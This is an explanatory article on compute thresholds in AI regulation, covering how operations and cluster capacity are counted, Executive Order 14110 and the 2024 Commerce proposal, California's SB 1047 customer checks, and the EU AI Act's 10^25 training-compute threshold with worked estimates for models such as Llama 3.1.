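# Cluster capacity thresholds and cumulative training-compute thresholds in AI rules

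## Operations, operations per second, and why AI rules count them

Compute thresholds are numerical limits on computation that determine which computers or artificial intelligence (AI) models fall under a regulation. A capacity threshold applies to a cluster, a group of machines networked to work on one job, if it can perform more than a given number of operations per second. A total-compute threshold applies to a model if it was trained with more than a given number of operations. Executive Order 14110, which the United States issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set a capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second and a total-compute threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's AI Act has a total-compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

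An operation is one arithmetic step by a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. Its usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. Operations per second, written FLOP/s, measure speed, so FLOP differs from FLOP/s as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the A100, an older chip from the American company NVIDIA, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

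### Chips and the stages of training

An AI model consists mainly of parameters, a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers little by little as the model processes data, and each adjustment takes several operations for each parameter in use. AI chips perform large numbers of these operations in parallel. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and a frontier developer needs thousands of chips.

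A training run is one training job from start to finish, including any restarts. Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, traditionally by far the largest stage, the model processes a very large amount of mostly raw text and acquires its general command of language. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model on a smaller, more selective set of examples so that it follows instructions or performs well at a particular kind of task. Inference is the use of a model to produce answers, which doesn't change its parameters. The same chips can be used for pre-training, fine-tuning and inference.

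Pre-training still accounts for nearly all the training compute of some models, but the proportions are shifting. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), a report on an Italian language model, says that pre-training took about 235,000 of roughly 250,000 chip-hours. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model, whose pre-training occupied 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts, then occupied about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, more than twice as many chip-days. Most of those chips were doing inference, with between four and five and a half generating attempts for every one that updated the parameters. Chips that generate text typically run well below their rated speed, so chip-days overstate reinforcement learning's share of the operations.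 Still, the comparison fits poorly with Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators should measure pre-training alone, which rested partly on the observation that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total.

### Why one chip has several rated speeds

A chip's speed depends partly on numeric precision, the number of binary digits (bits) it uses to store each number. A 16-bit number is less precise than a 64-bit number, but the chip can move and multiply it faster. According to NVIDIA (2022), using an 8-bit format instead of a 16-bit one on its H100 chip halves the storage the data need and doubles the number of operations per second. Training tolerates lower precision well, so developers work mostly at 16 bits and increasingly at 8.

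Sparsity complicates the figures further. If enough of a model's parameters are zero, and the zeros fall in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications that involve them, which NVIDIA counts as a doubling of speed. NVIDIA's H100 product sheet gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, both with an asterisk. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, the asterisk means "with sparsity", and the values are half as large without sparsity.

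| Precision on an H100 (SXM version) | Without sparsity, trillion operations per second | With sparsity, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | no separate figure |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

So the number 1,979 can mean two different things, and the highest figure for AI work is four times the lowest. Engineers who report on training generally use the 16-bit figure without sparsity. That figure, 989 trillion operations per second, also defines the H100-equivalent, a common unit for comparing clusters of different chips.

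The choice of precision and sparsity matters much more for a capacity threshold than for a total-compute threshold. If a legal limit in operations per second specifies neither, the number of H100s it permits can vary fourfold depending on how it is read. But training a given model on given data takes the same number of multiplications whether the numbers are 16 bits long or 8, so a developer who switches to the shorter format finishes sooner without much changing the total, provided that the rule counts an 8-bit operation as one operation.

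### From speed to total

Speed and total are linked by a simple identity:

C = R × u × T

Here C is the total number of operations, R is the cluster's theoretical peak capacity in operations per second, T is the running time in seconds, and u is utilisation, the share of R that the training run achieves.

*Neurograf v1* (2026) illustrates the identity on a small scale. It documents the pre-training of five Romanian language models, one after another, on four H100s. The chips' combined peak R was about 3.96 × 10^15 operations per second, and the running time T was 59.2 days, or 5.1 million seconds. At full speed they would have performed about 2 × 10^22 operations. The project reports 9.06 × 10^21, which implies an average utilisation of about 45%. Utilisation ranged from 12% for the smallest model to about 51% for two of the middle-sized ones.

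Chips spend much of their time waiting, which keeps u far below 1. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) lists memory bandwidth (the rate at which numbers reach the part of the chip that multiplies them), delays in the network between chips, and software overhead as causes. It also cites the 38–43% that the developers of Llama 3.1 achieved on clusters of H100s. A round 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job of that type. Chips can also fall short of their rated peak without any network involved. In tests for *LLMQ* (2025), one NVIDIA data-centre chip reached only about three quarters of its advertised speed on a single large multiplication, though two cheaper consumer chips slightly exceeded theirs.

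Recent reports often give figures well under 40%. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish legal language models, reports a median of 18.7% for its larger model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for pre-training when the job was running steadily, and 18% when the average includes the slow minutes after each restart. The job had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. The cluster typically took about ten minutes to resume training and another half hour or so to regain 90% of its usual speed. Only 77% of the calendar time went into steps that were kept in the final model; the rest went to failures, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. For someone who knows only the run's calendar dates, the relevant u is therefore roughly 18% of 77%, or 14%.

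A second way of calculating the total provides a check on that figure. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, distinguishes a hardware-based approach, which works from chips and time, from an architecture-based approach, which works from the design of the model. A common architecture-based formula multiplies six operations by the number of parameters active at each step and by the number of tokens (the word fragments into which developers cut text). Processing a token takes about two of those six operations per parameter, and working out the adjustment takes the other four. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The hardware-based approach, with 6,144 chips at a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second each and a utilisation of 14%, gives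 about 3.6 × 10^24, which is within a tenth of the architecture-based estimate.

An outsider who assumed the customary 40% utilisation for the whole 21.9 days would have calculated about 1.05 × 10^25 operations, three times the actual figure and just over the European threshold. The number of chips and the dates are easier to find out than utilisation, which the developer measures and others mostly guess.

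### The case for computation as a proxy

Regulators want to identify models capable of serious harm, but they can't measure that capacity before a model exists, or very reliably afterwards. Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for counting training operations instead. They start from scaling laws, the empirical regularity that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training computation rises. Fewer errors tend to mean broader abilities, which tend to mean more ways to misuse the model and higher stakes when it fails. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is loose, and they call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore want a threshold to serve as a first filter that obliges a developer to notify the regulator and evaluate the model. The results of the evaluation would then determine which safeguards are necessary. Much of the criticism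 of compute thresholds is aimed at a stronger use of them than this.

The practical advantages of counting operations are easier to defend. A developer chooses the size of a model and the quantity of data in advance, and so can estimate the total before training begins, when a regulator can still ask for precautions. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. Most universities and small firms also cannot afford computation on this scale. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and 10^26 at about $70 million, assuming a rental price they acknowledge is optimistic. For EngGPT2, a smaller developer's model, Ciarfaglia and colleagues multiplied peak speed, utilisation and chip-hours for each stage. They arrived at a total of 5.7 × 10^22 operations, at a cost of about €500,000, and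 concluded that the model was far below the European threshold and so free of the obligations attached to it. With their older chips and utilisation of 21% or less, reaching 10^25 would have cost closer to €90 million than $7 million. The threshold does spare small developers, but the cost of reaching it varies widely between developers and falls as chips improve.

Training computation predicts performance fairly well among the best language models and rather badly elsewhere, on the evidence of *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper examines 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimates how much of the variation in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, each of several factors could explain. Computation accounted for 80–90% of the variation among the best-performing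 models, but 32% across all 809. Within a single developer's range, after adjustment for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned computation into test performance 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50 over the period.

These results support a threshold that sits near the frontier and moves with it. They give much weaker support to a fixed threshold, because as the largest runs grow, it falls further below the frontier, into the range where computation predicts ability poorly, while models beneath it keep improving. Both conclusions are tentative because the data stop in early 2025 and Mertens and colleagues calculated computation from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out most of the computation that a reinforcement learning campaign like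 Beam's would add.

These arguments support counting the operations used to train a model. They apply only indirectly to a cluster's capacity because, as Heim and Koessler point out in a footnote, capacity is about possessing infrastructure, which may be used for inference as readily as for training. Some proposals limit both. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A capacity threshold depends on what a cluster could do, so a cluster can exceed it as soon as its owner switches it on, before it has trained anything. A total-compute threshold counts the operations actually used to make a model, so a long enough training run can exceed it even on a cluster well below the capacity limit.

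## Rules triggered by the capacity of a computing cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on large computing clusters as well as on large models. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the secretary 90 days to begin. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Only companies had to report models, but anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report it, including individuals and universities. They had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not who used it or for what. They did not need permission to build or run it.

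The order left it to the secretary to decide which clusters counted, and set a default definition to apply until then. The default covered any cluster whose machines were in one data centre, were connected by a fast network, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

### The order's definition, phrase by phrase

The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". The order defines 33 terms, but not "datacenter" or "computing cluster", so it's unclear whether two neighbouring buildings count as one data centre or two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of large AI data centres, treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one site. A regulator who followed that practice would count fewer and larger clusters than one who assessed each building separately, which matters to owners who split hardware between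 buildings.

The network had to run at over 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second. During training, chips constantly exchange the adjustments they have worked out, so a fast network distinguishes a cluster that can train one large model from a hall of unrelated servers. The condition matters because some groups of AI chips lack the networking that the most demanding AI jobs need, as Epoch AI points out in the notes to an older database. "Transitively connected" means that machines needn't have direct links to each other, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. The order does not specify whether the 100 gigabits refer to a single cable, a chip or a whole machine, which matters because a machine with eight chips may have eight or more cables.

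"Theoretical maximum" refers to peak capacity, R in the identity C = R × u × T, which does not depend on utilisation. A regulator can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, without records from inside the cluster. This avoids the guesswork that made Beam's training total hard to estimate from outside. The order sets the threshold at a maximum "of" 10^20, whereas its neighbouring clause on models uses "greater than" 10^26. Read literally, "of" would cover only a cluster with exactly that capacity, but the drafters presumably meant "at least".

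The last words, "for training AI", can modify either the capacity or the cluster. If they modify the capacity, the owner must use the chip's speed at the kind of arithmetic used in training rather than, say, its much lower 64-bit speed. If they modify the cluster, an owner whose chips only answer users' questions could claim to be exempt. The first reading fits the grammar better, since the words directly follow "operations per second".

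The order's definition of a floating-point operation doesn't specify a numeric precision. AGORA's archived copy, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), defines the term as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The definition also mentions an integer "of fixed precision", but that only describes how computers store such numbers, and it fits an 8-bit format as well as a 64-bit one. Including assignments is also odd, because an assignment only stores a value and chip makers don't count it in their rated speeds.

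The order also used its cluster definition in a provision on foreigners who rent American computing power. It told the secretary to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a sufficiently capable model. Until the secretary defined such models, a model qualified only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the definition. A foreign customer could therefore exceed that total on a smaller cluster without triggering a report.

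### The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft regulation in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and invited comments for a month. The draft kept the 10^20 figure but changed most of the surrounding provisions.

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One data centre | No condition |
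| Network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Capacity | "Of" 10^20 operations per second | Greater than 10^20 operations per second |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Multiply-accumulate | Not mentioned | Two operations |
| Precision | Not fixed | Not fixed |

Without the location condition, two sites joined by a fast enough link could count as one cluster. The extent of this change is uncertain because the draft regulation still requires "data center networking", and a lawyer could argue that a cable between two cities doesn't qualify. However, the bureau's summary of the definition, one page earlier, omits the words "data center". The higher network speed would have narrowed the definition, dropping clusters whose networks ran between 100 and 300 gigabits per second.

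The draft counts a multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, as two operations, which follows industry convention. Multiply-accumulates make up nearly all the arithmetic in training. The chip does each one in a single step, so an owner could otherwise have counted it as one operation and halved the cluster's apparent speed.

The phrase "without sparsity" rules out the doubled ratings that chip makers advertise. But the draft doesn't name a numerical precision, an omission that is hard to explain because the bureau had plainly thought about how people misread data sheets.

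Notices would have been due quarterly, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each would have had to list relevant activities planned for the six months after its due date. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters. The duty would have applied to US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

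The draft fits cluster owners less well than model developers. It applies to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, whereas the order also covered already possessing one. The bureau promised to ask about training activities, ownership of model weights, safety tests, and other matters of model safety or national security. This list omits location and total computing power, two of the three facts about clusters that the order called for. The list was a minimum, so the bureau could still have asked for them.

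Few companies would have had to report. In a single estimate covering both the model and cluster thresholds, the bureau said that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them, and it described all of these as well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

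### Converting 10^20 into chips

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, so a cluster needs about 101,000 of them to reach 10^20 operations per second. At 8 bits, it needs about 50,500.

| How the H100's speed is counted | H100s needed for 10^20 | Possible under the order | Possible under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 101,000 | yes | yes |
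| 8-bit, without sparsity | 50,500 | yes | yes |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 50,500 | yes | no |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,300 | yes | no |

So the order permits a fourfold range and the proposal a twofold one. Real clusters fall within those ranges. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists Tesla's Cortex cluster at about 66,000 H100-equivalents. Its capacity is 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, which is over the threshold, and 6.5 × 10^19 at 16 bits, which is under. The index also lists two Meta clusters with 24,576 H100s each. Even on the most inclusive reading, with 8 bits and sparsity, each reaches 9.7 × 10^19, about 3% below the threshold.

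"Theoretical maximum" arguably refers to the fastest precision a chip offers, which would favour the 8-bit figure. But "for training AI" suggests the precision developers train in, which was mostly 16-bit when Biden signed the order. A regulation could have settled the question by specifying the number of bits or setting a separate threshold for each format.

Newer chips further reduce the number needed to reach the threshold. Reflection trained Beam on chips rated at 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and about 44,000 of those reach 10^20 operations per second. Reflection used 6,144 of them for pre-training, which is about 14% of the threshold capacity. A cluster that reaches the threshold is still expensive. The most recent buildings in Epoch's data suggest a capital cost of around $3 billion for 101,000 H100-equivalents and about $1.5 billion for 50,500.

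### How many sites now exceed it

At least nine sites exceeded 10^20 operations per second in November 2026, even when counted at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI gives figures for the five largest, and another of its pages, *AI data centers updates* (2026), adds three. The ninth is Colossus 1, which had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 10^20 at 16 bits |
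|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 14.6 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 10.1 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 8.1 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 7.6 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 7.6 |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | 293,000 | 2.9 |
| Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Aiken | 147,000 | 1.5 |
| Meta Los Lunas | 134,000 | 1.3 |

Counting at 8 bits would add at least four sites: Tesla's Cortex, two Huawei sites in China with 81,000 and 53,000 H100-equivalents, and Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska. An American rule would hardly have applied to the Huawei sites. Papillion had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and may have passed the 16-bit threshold since. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed. For any chip that doubles its speed between 16 and 8 bits, as the H100 does, the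 number of H100-equivalents is the same at either precision. For other chips, the table's last column is only approximate.

When Commerce published its proposal, the threshold was almost exactly equal to the capacity of the largest site in Epoch's series. Nine days earlier, Colossus 1 had become the first site in the series to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 16 bits, 100,000 H100s perform 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the threshold. Two years later, the largest site had nearly 15 times the threshold capacity. By Epoch's dating, three of the nine sites (Los Lunas, Lake Mariner and Aiken) crossed the 16-bit threshold within eleven days of each other in October and November 2026.

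This count of sites may not match the number of clusters as the order defines them. The definition depends on networking, and Epoch notes that the buildings of a site "may or may not be networked together". A site of 134,000 H100-equivalents could consist of two separate clusters, each below the threshold at 16 bits. The five largest sites are big enough that each very probably contains at least one cluster above the threshold, but this is less certain for the smaller sites.

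But Epoch AI's database also omits some sites. It generally includes a site only if it will draw roughly 100 megawatts when complete, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At Aiken, 147,000 H100-equivalents draw 129 megawatts. At that rate, the roughly 101,000 needed to reach 10^20 operations per second would draw under 90 megawatts, so a cluster can exceed 10^20 and still be too small for the database. The database launched with 13 American sites, which held only about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It has since grown to 99 sites. The count of nine is best treated as a minimum for sites and a rough guide for clusters.

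### What a cluster's capacity reveals

The main advantage of a capacity threshold is early warning. A cluster takes many months to build and is hard to hide during construction, whereas a regulator using a total-compute threshold has to rely on the developer's plans until training is well under way. Under the 2024 proposal's calendar, the owners of the three sites that crossed the capacity threshold in autumn 2026 would have had to give notice by 15 July at the latest, more than three months ahead.

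Measuring a cluster's capacity also requires little from its owner. Counting chips and reading a data sheet reveals nothing about a model's design, training data or code, which developers most want to keep secret. Epoch has produced tolerable estimates from satellite pictures and building permits, without the owners' help, although a revision in November 2026 cut its figure for one of the Huawei sites from 97,000 to 53,000.

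A cluster used only for inference, or running finished models, can matter as much as one used for training, because it determines how many copies of a model can work at once. Inference does not count toward a cumulative training-compute threshold, but the cluster's full capacity counts toward a capacity threshold if "for training AI" refers to the type of arithmetic being measured rather than the cluster's purpose.

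A capacity threshold applies whatever the cluster is used for, which is also its main weakness. A large cluster may be training a frontier model, serving millions of users or doing dozens of small jobs for different customers, and the owner's report would look the same in each case. The report may not even identify the user. Epoch lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and its competitor Anthropic as the user, and Oracle owns the site at Abilene that OpenAI uses. The order asked for reports from those who "possess" a cluster, which clearly covers Oracle. It is debatable whether this also covers a tenant with exclusive use. If it doesn't, the government would learn about the cluster but not about the developer using it.

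The capacity threshold also doesn't account for how long a cluster runs. A cluster with a capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second performs none while idle, but at 40% utilisation it performs about 3.5 × 10^24 a day, or 1.3 × 10^27 a year, which is more than twelve times the order's model threshold.

These gaps are serious for finding dangerous models, but they matter less for keeping a list of places where someone could train one, which is all the order required. A government that wanted to know what happened in those places would need a second source of information, and a California bill made the companies that run the clusters responsible for supplying it.

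### Customer checks in California's SB 1047

The bill's text, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), borrowed the order's definition and clarified it. It required a capacity of "at least" 10^20, which removed the problem with the order's "of". It covered any such cluster that "can be used for training artificial intelligence", which clearly included one that was running inference but could be used for training. Like the later Commerce proposal, the bill had no co-location condition. It also didn't specify the numerical precision or mention sparsity.

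Operating such a cluster created no duty to report to the state. Instead the operator had to have written procedures for any customer who used enough computing resources to train a model covered by the bill, which for a new model meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Under those procedures the operator would:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose;
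- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the checks if the customer came back for that much computing power again;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer gained access, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

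The California State Assembly, in a committee analysis, called these "know your customer" requirements, a term from banking, where similar checks are meant to catch money laundering. The requirements cover much of what the federal clause leaves out. The capacity threshold determines which few operators must keep records, and those records show who used the machines and when.

The phrase "sufficient to train a covered model" is hard to apply because whether hardware is sufficient depends on how long it runs, and an operator who rents out chips by the week may not know how long the customer will stay. The bill dealt with repeated use but gave no method for adding up the separate weeks. It also relied on the operator's assessment of what the customer intended, and operators have a strong commercial reason to give customers the benefit of the doubt. The penalties were modest compared with the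 price of renting a cluster of this size, which is more than $50,000 an hour at any plausible rate. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

A company that trained models on its own cluster had no customer to check, but the bill's separate duties for developers partly filled this gap. The bill did not apply to government bodies, because its definition of a "person" covered only nongovernmental organisations.

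### What became of these rules

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, places its duties on developers, and the summary in a California Legislature analysis lists none for cluster operators. SB 53 keeps the earlier bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the state would first have to find the money for it.

The federal clause was short-lived and produced one known round of reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. According to the Federal Register notice, the survey also carried out the order's reporting requirements for clusters. But the bureau chose recipients by their models, so a firm that only owned a very large cluster may not have received it.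 The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential, and the closest figure to a published result is the estimate of zero to 15 companies.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which left the proposed rule without a purpose. The Commerce Department appears not to have issued a final version, and it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the draft. The draft cited the Defense Production Act as well as the order, so a later administration could probably revive the idea by regulation, without a new law from Congress.

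No AI law in force in late 2026 seems to use a cluster's capacity as its trigger. The European Union's AI Act and SB 53 both count the operations used to train a model. American export controls come closest to an exception. The version the Commerce Department issued in October 2022 restricts supplies for supercomputers in China and defines a supercomputer by its theoretical capacity, which must be at least 10^17 operations per second at 64 bits, or twice that at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. The department wrote the definition with scientific computing and weapons research in mind, and specified the numerical precision that the AI rules left open.

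## Rules triggered by the total computation used to train a model

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" more heavily than other general-purpose AI models. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. That figure is still in the text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Providers of these models (the companies that put them on the European market) must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

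The threshold matters only for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) identify partly by a second, lower total. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computation. The lower figure is only indicative. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech falls outside the rules even at 10^24 operations, and by the same logic it would stay outside at 10^26.

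A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The notice includes the estimated total computation, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. The provider can also include arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Benchmark results well below those of the leading models would be relevant evidence, but safeguards would not, because the Commission considers that a mitigated risk still exists. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

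The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, based on criteria that include the number of users, the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Because the Commission can exempt models above the threshold as well as designate models below it, the threshold is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, although a provider that exceeds it takes on the full set of duties straight away. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms.

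### What the European total includes

The Act explains "cumulative" in its preamble rather than in Article 51. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total covers computation used for anything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one). The Commission's guidelines give a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then list some cases.

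| Activity | Counted towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or starts from | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
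| Evaluations and safety tests | no |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | no |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach the new one (distillation) | no |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | no |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | no |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. For models that don't pose systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower definition that covers only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. A provider whose model is near 10^25 therefore has to calculate the broader total to find out which definition applies.

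Reflection's Beam model, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, shows how much can depend on the broader sum. Its reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, and between 1,600 and 2,100 of them were updating parameters. If those chips ran at the 18% utilisation of pre-training, they added at most 2 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to about 5 × 10^24, half the 10^25 threshold. The other chips, more than 8,000, were generating attempts at tasks. The guidelines don't mention such attempts by name, but the attempts fit the description of synthetic data well, because they are unpublished text that a model wrote and then learned from. If the generating chips averaged 5% utilisation, Beam's total would rise to about 7.5 × 10^24, and at a little over 10% it would cross the threshold.

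Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training computation, for three reasons. Fine-tuning used little computation, though this is no longer true for models like Beam. Scaling laws relate performance to pre-training computation, so they saw no empirical basis for attaching duties to a broader total. They also thought it impractical to measure again each time somebody fine-tuned a model, since other companies often do the fine-tuning.

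The practical objection is weaker than it was, because the Commission has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model, and the original provider needn't keep track of them. The point about scaling laws is harder to answer. An operation used to generate a discarded sample may add much less or much more to a model's abilities than one used in pre-training, but the European rule counts them equally. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. That gives regulators a reason to care about those improvements, but it also means that counting the operations used to make them is a poor measure of their effect.

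### Estimating the total from chips and from data

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must record their assumptions. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision, which removes an ambiguity that remained in the American capacity threshold.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the figures needed for both of the Commission's approaches. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens and reported using 30.84 million H100 hours. It achieved 38–43% utilisation, so 40% is a fair average.

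- From chips and hours: 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations.
- From parameters and data: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The estimates differ by about 16%, well within the margin. The first is probably higher because the chip-hours include time not spent on steady training. On either estimate, Llama 3.1's training compute is about four times the European threshold and less than half the American one.

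The margin matters more for models close to the threshold. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 operations could be within the Commission's 30% tolerance even if the true total is just over 10^25. Similarly, a model estimated at 1.4 × 10^25 could have a true total slightly below the threshold. Since the Commission also tells providers to keep monitoring their use of computation, a provider with an estimate just under 10^25 has reason to measure again rather than assume the model is below the threshold.

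The approaches can also disagree by far more than 30%, as one of the Commission's own examples appears to show. Its annex describes an unnamed "Model H", a language model with a billion parameters trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Dividing that by six and by a billion parameters gives about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the annex. Utilisation was much more likely far below 50%. Small models often use large chips inefficiently, and the smallest of the Neurograf models reached only 12%. The Commission's conclusion from Model H, that 10^23 is a typical total for models of this size, doesn't depend on the example. But a provider near 10^25 who assumed 50% utilisation could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

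The Commission offers the formula based on parameters for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at each step, and for those the calculation should use the number of active parameters. Data counts each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as 10 trillion tokens.

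The formula also omits the computation that relates each token to the others in the passage, which grows with the length of the passage. The Commission says this is negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens the model takes in at once, a condition practically every model meets. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites instead compares the length of the passage with the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For Llama 3.1, with a width of 16,384, the omitted computation is around 4% of the formula's result at 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the training, but around two thirds at 131,072, the length used in the final stage. A developer who trained mainly on very long passages and relied on the simple formula would report too low a total.

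Counting from chips can produce the opposite error. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Full recalculation raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to about eight, and a utilisation figure taken from the chip's own counters would include the extra two. The Commission allows providers to leave these out, so a developer has to know whether its utilisation figure includes them. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also finds that training compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures and calls for standard methods.

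### The American figure of 10^26

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, was the first American rule with a threshold for total training computation. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) set a general threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. Drafters can therefore set a separate threshold for a kind of model they believe is dangerous at a small scale, but they then have to define "primarily", which the order did not do.

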